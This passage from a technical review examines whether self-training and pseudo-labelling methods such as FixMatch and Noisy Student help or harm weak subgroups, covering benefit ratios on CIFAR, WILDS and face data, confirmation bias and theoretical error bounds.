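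On CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues trained the model to predict only the 20 broad classes, such as aquatic mammals, but scored it separately on the finer categories within them, such as dolphins and otters. They ran this experiment five times. The ratio again rose with baseline accuracy, and it was negative for some categories. Accuracy on the 20 broad classes alone would not have shown these differences.

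These plots differ a lot in how strong their evidence is. AG News has only four classes, so a line fitted to its four points is weak evidence. CIFAR-100 has a hundred points, but each is based on only 100 test images, so an accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Some of the negative ratios may therefore be due to chance, even after five runs.

The balanced Jigsaw set is also less balanced than it looks. It has 1,419 comments in each race subgroup, but the unbalanced data contain only 282 toxic comments that mention Latin people. The smaller subgroups in the balanced set presumably contain many repeated comments, which add little information.

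When the same team drew 400 labels from the unbalanced comments, three of the eight race subgroups lost accuracy, and subgroup size didn't determine which. The largest subgroup, toxic comments that mention white people, had a ratio of −0.10. The smallest, toxic comments that mention Latin people, had a ratio of 0.28, but only a tenth of its 282 comments, about 28, were used for testing.

### Few labels

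Losses are easier to find when labels are scarce. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Zhu and colleagues used only 150 labels, 20 for each of five classes and 10 for each of the other five. The unlabelled pictures had the same two-to-one imbalance. MixMatch lowered accuracy in two of the ten classes, and UDA lowered it in four. The experiment combined scarce labels with unequal classes, so it can't show how much each contributed to the losses. The team reports that weak classes don't always lose accuracy when there are more labels and the classes are more even.

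A second set of runs on CIFAR-100 varied only the number of labels and kept the categories equal. The table shows the mean and, in brackets, the standard deviation across the 100 finer categories.

| Labels per category | Accuracy after self-training | Benefit ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52.9% (32.4) | 0.49 (0.33) |
| 10 | 60.9% (28.6) | 0.54 (0.29) |
| 20 | 68.0% (23.5) | 0.56 (0.22) |
| 40 | 74.7% (16.8) | 0.66 (0.17) |

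The average ratio rises and the spread halves. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about 7 percent of the categories would have lost accuracy with 5 labels each, 3 percent with 10, and almost none with 40. These estimates are rough because the real distribution may have a longer tail of categories that lose accuracy, and part of the spread is measurement error. They suggest that a few dozen labels per category can prevent most losses on this dataset, while leaving large differences in how much each category gains.

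Chen and colleagues report the most extreme results. They trained FixMatch on CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, starting from ResNet50, an image network pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs. Among seven randomly chosen classes, accuracy rose from about 60 percent to 80 percent for some and fell from about 15 percent to zero for others.

As the previous section noted, average accuracy rose from 48.2 to 53.1 percent, but the twenty worst classes averaged only 1.0 percent after self-training, so the other eighty averaged about 66 percent. After 5,000 training steps, the model assigned no validation pictures to at least one class, although the validation set had the same number of pictures from every class.

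A weak class in one model may not be weak in another. Chen and colleagues compared two starting networks that had both learned from ImageNet, one with its labels and one without. The two networks did well on different CIFAR-100 classes, even with the same labelled CIFAR-100 pictures. Anyone who changes the starting network therefore needs to measure the subgroups again. The main FixMatch results also rest on a single choice of four labelled pictures per class, so they show that a collapse can happen but not how often it would happen with other choices.

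*Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect the most trouble when labels are scarce. If the teacher does badly on a minority group, its wrong pseudo-labels far outnumber the few correct labels from that group, and the student in effect ignores the correct ones.

### Weak subgroups that gained

Classes with low baseline accuracy sometimes improve. In Zhu and colleagues' balanced CIFAR-10 run, "dog" gained a little, although it remained one of the weakest classes. In the run with 150 labels, some classes with baseline accuracy below 30 percent also improved. The team suggests that unlabelled data can improve the model as a whole, so one class can gain without another losing. It also suggests that MixMatch and UDA have a chance to correct early mistakes because they renew their pseudo-labels throughout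 training.

Self-training also helps some whole datasets and hurts others. Chen and colleagues tried FixMatch on eleven image collections with four labels per class. With a network pretrained on ImageNet's labels, FixMatch raised accuracy at telling car models apart from 33.3 to 46.4 percent. Accuracy on textures started higher, at 47.7 percent, and rose by only 0.9 points, while accuracy on aircraft slipped from 25.4 to 25.2 percent. With a network pretrained without labels, accuracy fell from 47.9 to 43.9 percent on textures and from 37.5 to 36.8 percent on bird species. A user could have seen these last two drops in the average accuracy, without measuring subgroups.

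The more recent *Fairness Without Labels* (Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain for a demographic group on which a classifier initially did poorly. The researchers started with a publicly available classifier that labels faces as male or female, and tested it on 1,252 men and 1,252 women from a collection of mostly East Asian faces. It was right about nearly all the men but fewer than half of the women. They then trained it further on photographs from FairFace, a collection with similar numbers of people from seven racial groups, with the true labels hidden.

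| Further training on FairFace | Men | Women | Average | Faces labelled female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 97.9% | 48.6% | 73.3% | 25% |
| FixMatch | 97.4% | 54.1% | 75.7% | 28% |
| One round of pseudo-labels | 93.5% | 65.4% | 79.4% | 36% |
| FlexMatch | 67.8% | 90.6% | 79.2% | 61% |
| True labels | 95.4% | 79.7% | 87.5% | 42% |

The last column can be calculated from the accuracies for men and women, since the test set has equal numbers of each. It explains much of the table because the two subgroups are also the model's two classes, so a model that labels more faces "female" will usually do better on women and worse on men. The baseline labeled a quarter of the faces "female", although half were of women.

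FixMatch, with a confidence threshold of 0.9, raised women's accuracy by 5.5 points and barely changed men's. Measured in points, the gain went to the weaker group, which is the opposite of "the rich get richer". True labels would have raised women's accuracy by 31.1 points, so the benefit ratio for women is 0.18. The ratio is unusable for men because true labels lowered their accuracy.

FlexMatch, which sets a separate threshold for each class depending on how well the model has learned it, went much further. Accuracy rose by 42.0 points for women and fell by 30.2 points for men, which made men the worse group. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 48.6 to 67.8 percent and average accuracy rose by 5.9 points, so the result looks like a success on both of the usual measures. With only two classes, someone with a few labelled faces could probably undo part of the men's loss by requiring a higher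 probability before the model predicts "female".

Dong and colleagues report one result per setting, without the spread across runs. They also use a small classifier, ResNet18. As noted in the first section, FixMatch brings little average gain with the larger pretrained models now in use, but some subgroups could still gain or lose a lot.

### New hospitals, regions and cameras

In the CIFAR experiments the labelled and unlabelled pictures come from the same source, but in practice they often don't. For example, people may label slides from one hospital and then use the model in another. Sagawa and colleagues tested self-training on such shifts in the WILDS datasets. They tuned each method separately with a random search over its settings and, where suitable distortions existed, gave the baseline the same ones. The table shows the measure they chose for each task, with the standard deviation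 across runs in brackets. "Pseudo-Label" is Lee's method, and a dash means there is no result for that combination.

| Task and measure | Baseline | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | Full labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images, worst region (%) | 34.8 (1.5) | 33.7 (0.2) | 32.1 (2.0) | 37.8 (0.6) | 58.7 (1.4) |
| Tumours, new hospital (%) | 82.0 (7.4) | 67.7 (8.2) | 71.0 (4.9) | 86.7 (1.7) | – |
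| Animal species, new cameras (macro F1) | 32.2 (1.2) | 30.3 (0.4) | 31.0 (1.3) | 32.1 (0.7) | 44.0 (2.3) |
| Wealth of an area, worse of urban and rural (correlation) | 0.49 (0.06) | – | 0.30 (0.11) | 0.42 (0.11) | – |
| Toxic comments, worst group (%) | 66.6 (1.6) | 66.9 (2.6) | – | – | 69.4 (0.6) |
| Product reviews, 10th percentile of reviewers (%) | 54.2 (0.8) | 52.3 (1.1) | – | – | 56.4 (0.8) |

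Ten of the 13 self-trained results are below the baseline, though one by only 0.1. A faulty implementation is unlikely to be the cause, because all three self-training methods beat the baseline when Sagawa and colleagues ran them on a standard test that moves from photographs to sketches.

**Satellite images.** The models learned from labelled images taken before 2013 and classified land use in images from later years, with unlabelled images from those later years to help. True labels for the unlabelled images would have raised worst-region accuracy by 23.9 points. The ratios are therefore

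$$\text{Pseudo-Label: } \frac{-1.1}{23.9}\approx -0.05, \qquad \text{FixMatch: } \frac{-2.7}{23.9}\approx -0.11, \qquad \text{Noisy Student: } \frac{3.0}{23.9}\approx 0.13.$$

Sagawa and colleagues used between three and ten runs, depending on the dataset. If they used three for this one, the standard error is about 1.4 points for FixMatch's loss and about 0.9 points for Noisy Student's gain. In that case, the gain is fairly secure, but the loss could be due to chance.

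The worst region may differ from model to model, so these aren't quite benefit ratios for a region. Some conclusions still hold within a single run. If the lowest accuracy falls from 34.8 to 32.1 percent, the region now at 32.1 was at 34.8 or higher before, so it lost at least 2.7 points. If the lowest accuracy instead rises to 37.8 percent, the region that was worst before gained at least 3.0 points.

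**Hospitals.** The loss at the new hospital is much larger. Pseudo-Label lowered accuracy there by 14.3 points and FixMatch by 11.0. On slides from the hospitals that supplied the labels, both methods raised accuracy from 90.6 to 91.3 percent. A team that tested the model only on those slides would have seen a small improvement and might have sent a much worse model to the new hospital. The results vary a great deal between runs, but the two losses are still between two and four standard errors, depending on the number of runs.

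The unlabelled slides came from the new hospital, so they should have helped the model adapt. Baseline accuracy there was also far higher than for the weak CIFAR classes. High baseline accuracy therefore offers less protection when the unlabelled data differ from the labelled data.

Noisy Student improved results on both the satellite image and hospital tasks. Sagawa and colleagues suggest this is because its teacher is fixed, which is consistent with what Xie and Luong's team saw on ImageNet. But Noisy Student isn't safe in general. It lowered the correlation on the wealth task from 0.49 to 0.42 and made no difference on the animal species task.

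In the animal species experiment, the unlabelled pictures came from 3,215 cameras that were in neither the labelled set nor the test set. The measure was macro F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms into one score per species and gives every species equal weight. None of the methods improved macro F1, although true labels for the same pictures would have added 11.8 points, so the pictures contained useful information that the pseudo-labels didn't capture.

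The face study shows a similar effect when the unlabelled data cover only one population. When Dong and colleagues ran FixMatch on 12,233 photographs of Black people alone, accuracy on women in the test set, most of whom were East Asian, fell from 48.6 to 43.7 percent, while accuracy on men rose to 99.1 percent. Photographs of East Asian women alone matched the test set more closely. With these, FixMatch raised accuracy on women to 74.6 percent, but FlexMatch lowered it to 36.0 percent and lowered accuracy on men to 76.1 percent.

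On the two text datasets, comments and reviews, even true labels helped only a little, which makes the ratios unreliable. For comments, discussed in the previous section, the gain of 0.3 points is far smaller than the variation between runs. For reviews, the ratio is −1.9 divided by 2.2, or −0.86. That is by far the worst ratio in the table, but the loss of 1.9 points is smaller than FixMatch's loss of 2.7 points on satellite images.

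With three runs, the gain from true labels on the reviews could plausibly be between 0.9 and 3.5 points, so the same 1.9-point loss would give a ratio between about −2.1 and −0.5. The reviewers at the 10th percentile may also be different people before and after self-training. It is safer to conclude that self-training made the low end slightly worse, and that more labels of the same kind would not have improved it much either.

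### Studies that report less discrimination

Some researchers have concluded that unlabelled data make models fairer. What they measured and what else they changed explain most of the conflict with other findings.

*Fairness in Semi-Supervised Learning*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, first appeared online in 2020 and uses tables of personal data instead of pictures or text. On Adult, a census dataset, the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The method pseudo-labels the unlabelled records, draws equal numbers of men and women with high and low incomes, and repeats the draw 200 times to train 200 models that vote on each answer.

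Their measure of discrimination is the difference between two groups in how often the model predicts the favourable outcome:

$$\Gamma = \big|\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)\big|,$$

where *Ŷ* = 1 is a prediction of high income and *A* marks the group. A model with no difference has demographic parity. This isn't a measure of accuracy. Suppose 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women have high incomes. A perfect model has a Γ of 0.20, while a model that picks 20 people from each group has a Γ of zero but gets at least 10 people wrong in both. Self-training could reduce Γ and lower accuracy for both men and women at the same time.

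On Adult, with logistic regression, Γ fell from about 0.215 without any correction to 0.019 with the full method. Resampling only the labelled records reduced it to about 0.022, so nearly all of the improvement is possible without pseudo-labels, although the full method was also more accurate than this resampling. With a support vector machine instead of logistic regression, more unlabelled data slightly increased Γ.

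They also had many more labels than the image studies. They treated half of each dataset as labelled and trained on 80 percent of that half, which is more than 19,000 records for Adult. With that many labels, there is less reason to expect the collapse that Chen and colleagues saw with four labels per class.

The paper's theory allows for harm as well. It splits the difference in errors between groups into parts that come from the type of model, from the limited amount of training data, and from wrong labels. Unlabelled data can shrink the second part but add to the third. Unlabelled data help only if

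$$|V_{\text{labelled only}}| - |V_{\text{with pseudo-labels}}| \;\ge\; N_{\text{pseudo}},$$

where *V* is the part due to limited data and *N* is the difference between the groups in how many pseudo-labels are wrong. If the teacher makes far more mistakes on one group, the condition can fail. That is the case in which Zhu's team also expects the weaker group to lose.

Noroozi, Mojab and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Semi-Supervised Learning for Fairness using Neural Networks*, used Adult with only 100 labels, so scarcity can't explain why their result was favourable. They kept pseudo-labels above a threshold of 0.99 and found that more unlabelled data raised accuracy and reduced the difference in predictions between men and women. But they also trained the model to reduce that difference. Leaving out a term that keeps the network's weights small, the quantity it minimised was

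$$\mathcal{J} = \alpha\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{classification}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{fairness}}.$$

In the experiments that varied the amount of unlabelled data, α was between 0.001 and 0.005, so the fairness term had at least 99.5 percent of the weight. For demographic parity, computing that term requires each person's sex and the model's output, but no income label, true or predicted. Every unlabelled record therefore helped to estimate and reduce the difference between the sexes directly, whether or not its pseudo-label was right. Ordinary self-training has no such term, and the sensitive attribute is often missing from unlabelled data.

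In a third use of the term, pseudo-labels identify which group a person belongs to, which can mislead anyone searching for evidence on self-training. *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports that pseudo-labels narrowed by 28.78 percent the gap between men and women in how often the model recognised an emotion that was present. Overall accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percent. A separate model produced these pseudo-labels, which recorded the speaker's gender, not the emotion. The training procedure used them to give more weight to the group that was doing badly. This method can balance groups when nobody has recorded who belongs to which, but the result doesn't show whether a model can safely learn from its own guesses about emotions.

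In *Semi-Supervised Regression with Heteroscedastic Pseudo-Labels*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated people's ages from photographs with 5 percent of the training data labelled. Across all ages, their method reduced the average error from 6.14 years to 5.64, while a model with all the labels reached 4.71, a benefit ratio of 0.35. They also plotted errors by age and found that their method did better than an earlier semi-supervised method on older people, who have far fewer photographs in the data. But the plot doesn't compare their method with training on the labelled photographs alone, so older people could still have gained less than everyone else from self-training, or lost. Sun and colleagues warn that pseudo-labelling may amplify demographic imbalances in the data.

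## How a subgroup's early errors reinforce themselves

The usual explanation for these losses is confirmation bias, in which a model trains on its own wrong pseudo-labels and becomes more confident in the same mistakes. *DualFete* (2025), a paper on outlining structures in medical images, describes a cycle that leaves the model overconfident and hard to correct. If the model makes more mistakes on one subgroup at the start, self-training has more mistakes to reinforce in that subgroup.

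### How a wrong pseudo-label lasts

Suppose FixMatch is learning from an unlabelled photograph of a husky, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.96 on the weak copy.

1. The probability is above the threshold of 0.95, so "cat" becomes the pseudo-label. On the strong copy the network gives "cat" 0.60 and "dog" 0.35, for a loss of about 0.51.
2. Training reduces the loss by making "cat" more likely. The network computes a score for each class before it turns the scores into probabilities. The push on a score is proportional to 1 − *p* for the pseudo-label's class and to −*p* for every other class. Here "cat" gets a push of +0.40 and "dog" a push of −0.35.
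3. The two copies depend on the same features, so "cat" also becomes more likely on the weak copy, rising to 0.97, for instance. The next time the photograph comes up, it passes the threshold again with the same wrong label.
4. Once the network gives "cat" 0.99 on both copies, the loss is only 0.01. The mistake now costs almost nothing.

Only other pictures can reverse this. A labelled dog helps if the network uses the same features to recognise it and the husky. But if all the labelled dogs are spaniels, the network can learn that spaniels are dogs and still call huskies cats. Once it gives those spaniels a 0.98 probability of being dogs, each one pushes the "dog" score up by only 0.02.

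A wrong label also affects similar pictures. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning*, work out how one training step on an unlabelled example *u* changes the prediction for another example *x*. For small steps,

$$\Delta \log p(y \mid x) \approx -r\;T(x)\;K(x,u)\;G(u,\hat q),$$

where *r* is the step size and *G* is the slope of the loss with respect to the scores, given the pseudo-label. *K* measures how far the two examples depend on the same weights, and *T* converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. Two huskies will usually have a large *K*, so a wrong label on one makes the same mistake more likely on the other.

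Cheng and colleagues illustrated this by tracking a network's prediction for a handwritten 4. Correct pseudo-labels gradually raised the probability of "4", while wrong ones lowered it and raised the probability of "7". When the training data contained far more examples of some digits than others, the network came to give the common "0" a higher probability than "4", whether the pseudo-labels were right or wrong.

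They also checked for bias towards common classes with a simple test that Lee and Kim introduced in 2024. They gave the network a solid-colour image, which contains no evidence for any class, and its predictions came to match the class frequencies in the training data. Anyone can run this check during training, but it won't reveal a bias against one breed within the "dog" class.

*Collaboration of Teachers for Semi-supervised Object Detection* (2024) shows an example from object detection, where a model finds and names the objects in a picture. An ordinary teacher and student mislabelled a bottle and never corrected the mistake.

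### What Arazo and colleagues tested

In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) measured confirmation bias and tried two ways to reduce it. They first trained a 13-layer network on the labelled pictures for ten passes. They then gave every unlabelled picture a soft pseudo-label (the network's full set of class probabilities) and updated it after each pass. They used no confidence threshold.

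To see whether the network was becoming surer of its mistakes, they looked only at the pictures it got wrong and computed

$$r_t = -\frac{1}{M_t}\sum_{m=1}^{M_t}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c(x_m),$$

where *M*ₜ is the number of wrong predictions in pass *t* and *C* is the number of classes. With ten classes, the measure is 2.3 if the network is completely undecided. It is about 6.1 if the network gives one wrong class 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly. Under plain pseudo-labelling it rose sharply during training.

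One remedy was mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels in the same random proportion *m*:

$$x = m\,x_p + (1-m)\,x_q, \qquad y = m\,y_p + (1-m)\,y_q.$$

Mixup trains the network on blended targets. This lowers the network's confidence in every answer, including the wrong ones, but doesn't correct wrong labels.

The other remedy was to include a minimum number of labelled pictures in every batch. With 500 labels in CIFAR-10 and batches of 100, an average batch had about one labelled picture, so the pseudo-labels dominated the loss. Arazo and colleagues raised the number to 16 by repeating labelled pictures. The table shows the percentage of validation pictures that the network got wrong.

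| Training | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labels | 52.4 | 11.4 | 48.5 |
| With 16 labelled pictures per batch | 35.1 | 10.9 | 46.6 |
| With mixup | 32.1 | 7.2 | 41.8 |
| With both | 13.7 | 6.9 | 38.8 |

With 500 labels, the two remedies together removed nearly three quarters of the errors. With 4,000 labels, they helped much less, and nearly all the benefit came from mixup. Using 64 labelled pictures per batch was too many, and raised the error on the 500-label task to 19.4 percent.

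The result also depended on the network. Another network, Wide ResNet-28-2, still had an error of 29.5 percent with both remedies and 500 labels, because it fitted the wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the labelled pictures. Randomly disabling a tenth of its units during training and adding colour distortions reduced the error to 10.9 percent.

Arazo and colleagues trained the network in all these runs with one term that pushed it to predict each class equally often and another that made its predictions more confident. When they weakened the balancing term and strengthened the confidence term, the error with 500 labels reached 84.0 percent, close to the 90 percent of random guessing. When they restored a strong balancing term and kept the strong confidence term, the error fell to 23.4 percent. This suggests that confident pseudo-labels can collapse into a few classes unless training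 keeps the classes balanced. Using a balancing term requires knowing the class shares, and it can't protect a subgroup that has no class of its own, such as a breed or a hospital.

Arazo and colleagues studied only balanced classes and reported only average errors, so their results don't show whether the weakest classes also improved.

### Why early errors matter most

Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, studied when confirmation bias sets in. They trained a small network with FlexMatch on two crescent-shaped clouds of points, using 2, 5, 10 or 20 labels per class. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labels per class, but much less accurate with 2. After the first 25 of 200 training steps, the network corrected very few of its wrong pseudo-labels.

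They then grouped nearby points to get better pseudo-labels, and supplied these for a short period either at the start of training or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Over 20 repetitions, the earlier they supplied the better labels, the more final accuracy improved. The experiment used two-dimensional points, which are far simpler than photographs, but it varied the timing directly, which most studies of confirmation bias don't do.

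Confirmation bias still occurs with large pretrained models. *CW-BASS v2* (2026) trained student models to outline objects using pseudo-labels from a teacher built on DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model. In small-batch runs, students with adaptive rules for accepting pseudo-labels peaked within five passes through the data and then declined steeply. The paper interprets this pattern as a characteristic sign of confirmation bias, but draws only qualitative conclusions from these runs, which a computing deadline cut short. A small subgroup's accuracy could peak early and decline while average accuracy keeps rising, so it helps to plot each subgroup's accuracy throughout training.

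### Data bias and training bias

Chen and colleagues divide a class's pseudo-label errors into data bias, which exists before self-training starts, and training bias, which self-training adds. Write *B*ₖ for the share of class *k*'s examples with a wrong pseudo-label. Then

$$\text{data bias}_k = B_k(\text{baseline}) - B_k(\text{perfect labels}), \qquad \text{training bias}_k = B_k(\text{self-trained}) - B_k(\text{baseline}).$$

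Perfect labels contain no errors, so data bias is the baseline model's error rate on the class. Training bias is the drop in accuracy after self-training, and it is negative when accuracy rises. Among the invented subgroups from the earlier sections, C has a data bias of 70 points and a training bias of 6. B has a data bias of 50 points and a training bias of −10, because self-training helped it. Most of C's final error therefore existed before self-training began. Some of it may be unavoidable, since even the full-label model got 25 percent of C wrong.

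When Chen and colleagues changed the labelled pictures or the pretrained network, the classes that did badly also changed, which is the evidence for data bias. They argue that the learned boundary will end up in the wrong place if the few labelled pictures of one class happen to lie near the true boundary and those of another lie far from it. Pretrained features can have the same effect by changing which pictures lie close together. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments show only that the accuracies change and don't measure the distances.

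The evidence for training bias is that FixMatch widened the gaps between classes, as the previous section described. On average it accepted more than 70 percent of the unlabelled pictures in CIFAR-100, while the accuracy of its pseudo-labels kept falling and ended below 60 percent. If it was still accepting 70 percent at the end, about 14,000 pictures had wrong pseudo-labels, compared with 400 true labels. FixMatch puts labelled pictures in every batch, so they influence training more than their small number would suggest, but there were too few to correct the weakest classes.

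This kind of decline is harder to reverse in a pretrained network. Chen and colleagues found that a network trained from scratch gradually recovered after a sudden drop in accuracy, but a pretrained network did not, partly because training on bad labels had overwritten its useful features. Accuracy improved in a modified network where the part that produced pseudo-labels never trained on them, which supports the idea that the feedback itself does harm.

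*How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning* (Gilhuber, Hvingelby and colleagues, 2023) examines features of the data that can start the cycle, using three versions of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. In the first, half of the classes had only about a tenth as many examples as the rest. In the second, most of the digits were ambiguous. In the third, one writing style dominated each class and the others were rare. All three led to confirmation bias, and in some cases semi-supervised learning did worse than training on the labelled examples alone, even after the researchers labelled more examples at random. The third version is closest to a hidden subgroup, because counting the examples in each class wouldn't reveal the rare styles.

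### A bound on the error after self-training

Zhu and colleagues express the argument as a formula. They consider two rounds of training. A baseline model learns from *N*_L labelled examples and then labels another *N*_U, and a student learns from all *N* = *N*_L + *N*_U. The derivation has four steps.

1. Write *R* for the student's true error rate and *R̃* for how often it disagrees with the labels in its training data, pseudo-labels included. Then *R* = (*R* − *R̃*) + *R̃*.
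2. If the student agrees with a label and is still wrong, the label must be wrong. The difference *R* − *R̃* therefore can't exceed the share of training labels that are wrong. If the baseline model's error rate is η′ and all the original labels are correct, this share is η = η′*N*_U/*N*.
3. The student can also disagree with the pseudo-labels. Part of this comes from the pseudo-labels themselves, if they spread their probability over several classes. Zhu and colleagues write this part as P(*Ỹ* ≠ *Ỹ*\*), the chance that a label drawn from those probabilities differs from the most likely one. It is zero if every pseudo-label names a single class.
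4. The rest comes from having a limited number of examples. Hoeffding's inequality says that the measured and true error rates of a classifier chosen in advance differ by more than √(ln(4/δ)/2*N*) with a probability of at most δ/2. Zhu and colleagues apply it to both the student and the best possible classifier, which gives a total allowance of √(2 ln(4/δ)/*N*).

Together these steps give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

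$$R \;\le\; \eta'\frac{N_U}{N} \;+\; P(\tilde Y \ne \tilde Y^*) \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{N}}.$$

For models trained on true labels only, the bound has the same allowance for limited data, with *N*_L for the baseline model and *N* for the full-label model. It also has a term for ambiguity in the true labels. Zhu and colleagues assume that the true labels and the pseudo-labels are equally ambiguous, then put the three bounds into the definition of the benefit ratio in place of the accuracies. The estimated benefit ratio for a subgroup is

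$$\widehat{\mathrm{BR}} = 1 - \frac{\eta}{\Delta}, \qquad \Delta = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{N_L}} - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{N}},$$

where *N*_L and *N* now count the subgroup's own examples. Δ stands for the benefit of having more examples and η for the harm from wrong pseudo-labels.

For a subgroup with 5,000 examples, 25 of them labelled, setting δ to 0.05 gives Δ = 0.592 − 0.042 = 0.550. If the baseline model gets 30 percent of the subgroup wrong, η is 0.30 × 4,975/5,000, or 0.2985, and the estimated ratio is about 0.46. If it gets 60 percent wrong, the ratio is about −0.09. The formula therefore matches the "rich get richer" pattern, with a loss for any subgroup whose baseline error is above about 55 percent.

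### Where the formula breaks down

This calculation compares upper limits on the error, which can be far above the actual error. In the example where the baseline model's actual error is 30 percent, the formula uses 59.2 percent. The upper limit for the self-trained model is 29.85 + 4.2, or about 34 percent. The gain from self-training looks large only because 34 is compared with 59.2 instead of 30. Since 34 is above 30, the calculation doesn't guarantee that self-training reduces the actual error.

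The example with a loss has a different problem because its baseline error of 60 percent exceeds the theory's limit of 59.2 percent. Real baseline models also exceed the limit easily. With 500 labels and unambiguous true labels, the limit is about 13 percent, but Arazo and colleagues' baseline model on CIFAR-10 had an error of 37.6 percent, even with mixup. This happens because step 4 assumes a classifier chosen in advance. A trained network is chosen because it fits the labelled examples, so it can fit them perfectly and still do badly on new ones. A correct bound needs another term for the range of functions the network could have learned. Zhu and colleagues mention that their analysis can be extended this way, but the estimated ratio omits the term.

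The formula's predictions can also have the wrong sign. With 4,000 labels, or 400 per class, Arazo and colleagues' baseline model had an error of 15.9 percent. For a class with that error, the formula gives Δ = 0.106 and an estimated ratio of −0.38, so it predicts a loss. But pseudo-labels reduced the average error to 6.0 percent.

The bound also treats all *N* examples as independent, although every pseudo-label comes from the same model, trained on the same few labelled pictures. Zhu and colleagues note that the effective number of independent examples could be anywhere from *N*_L to *N*. The bound has no confidence threshold either, so it counts the errors in all the pseudo-labels rather than only the accepted ones. The estimated ratio is therefore a poor predictor of which subgroups will lose accuracy. It is still reasonable to expect more wrong pseudo-labels where the baseline model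 is weaker, but whether they lower accuracy depends on how the student learns from them.

### Why accuracy can actually fall

A student that copies its teacher exactly makes the same mistakes, so its benefit ratio is zero. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give an example with reviews where the teacher is a rule that calls any text containing "incredible" positive and any text containing "horrible" negative. A student that weighs only individual words can reproduce the rule by giving weight to only those two words. A student that starts from a pretrained representation of whole sentences learns more than the rule and makes fewer mistakes.

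Accuracy falls only if the student gets examples wrong that the baseline model got right. This can happen when the student generalises from neighbouring examples over several rounds. Suppose there are two classes, and the student gives each example the majority label of three similar examples, whose labels are each wrong independently with probability *e*. The new error rate is 3*e*² − 2*e*³.

| Error rate at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
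|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 71.6% | 80.3% |

With two classes, self-training corrects a subgroup if more than half of its pseudo-labels start out right, and makes it worse if fewer than half do. With ten classes, the correct label can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are scattered over several classes. This may be why some CIFAR-10 classes improved from a baseline accuracy below 30 percent. When nearly all of a class's mistakes go to one other class, as when dogs are mistaken for cats, the correct label still needs close to half of the votes.

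Subgroups also share the same weights. Wrong labels on huskies can change features that the network uses for other dogs, and a small subgroup may have too few correct labels to change them back. Shoham and colleagues note that methods for correcting this kind of bias usually have guarantees only for an ideal end point that training never exactly reaches, which provide little information about what happens during training. Selection can also hurt a subgroup if the confidence threshold accepts more examples from strong subgroups than from weak ones.

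As the previous section noted, Zhu and colleagues explain the gains of some weak classes partly by the repeated renewal of pseudo-labels, which can correct early mistakes, so they call their two-round set-up a worst case. But more rounds help only if the labels improve each time, and in the lower row of the table each round makes them worse. *DMT* (2020) argues that renewing pseudo-labels during training is riskier than keeping them fixed, because the model keeps fitting new errors as its predictions change. In the same run, renewal could correct errors for some subgroups and reinforce them for others.

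### When self-training corrects errors

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known theory of error correction, which relies on a property called expansion. Two examples are neighbours if small alterations to each can produce the same input. A class expands by a factor *c* if every small enough set of its examples has a neighbourhood at least *c* times as large, up to the whole class. A small enough set of wrongly labelled examples therefore has many correctly labelled neighbours. If the student has to give neighbours the same label, it can't keep the wrong labels without contradicting many correct ones.

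Their theorem requires that fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong in every class, and that *c* is above 3. A student that best balances fitting the pseudo-labels against treating neighbours alike then satisfies

$$\mathrm{Err}(\text{student}) \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\mathrm{Err}(\text{teacher}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu,$$

where μ bounds the share of examples whose true class an alteration can change. In this formula *c* can't be higher than 1 divided by the error rate of the worst class. If 10 percent of that class's pseudo-labels are wrong, the bound can promise at best 2/9 of the teacher's average error. At 25 percent it promises at best two thirds, and close to a third almost nothing. One bad class therefore weakens the guarantee for the whole dataset.

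Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only average error. If a subgroup makes up 10 percent of the data, its error could be 60 percent while the average error is only 6 percent. A distinctive subgroup can also violate the expansion condition. Suppose one breed makes up 5 percent of the dogs and has no neighbours among the other breeds. Its neighbourhood then contains only the breed itself, so *c* is 1, and if the teacher mislabels the whole breed, there are no correctly labelled neighbours to correct the errors.

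*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) extends the theorem to a weighted error, in which mistakes on some classes count for more. A user can then give weak classes more weight, but the guarantee still applies to the total weighted error over all classes.

Lang and colleagues come closer to a result for subgroups. They divide the data into parts that each have a single true label, which could be breeds, and require the teacher to mislabel fewer than half of the examples it labels in each part. They allow the teacher to leave some examples unlabelled, as happens with a confidence threshold, and show how to check for expansion on a finite sample. In their analysis, a student corrects its teacher's mistakes when it can't fit them without making other errors. By that reasoning, scattered mistakes are easier to correct than mistakes that follow a simple pattern, such as calling every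 husky a cat.

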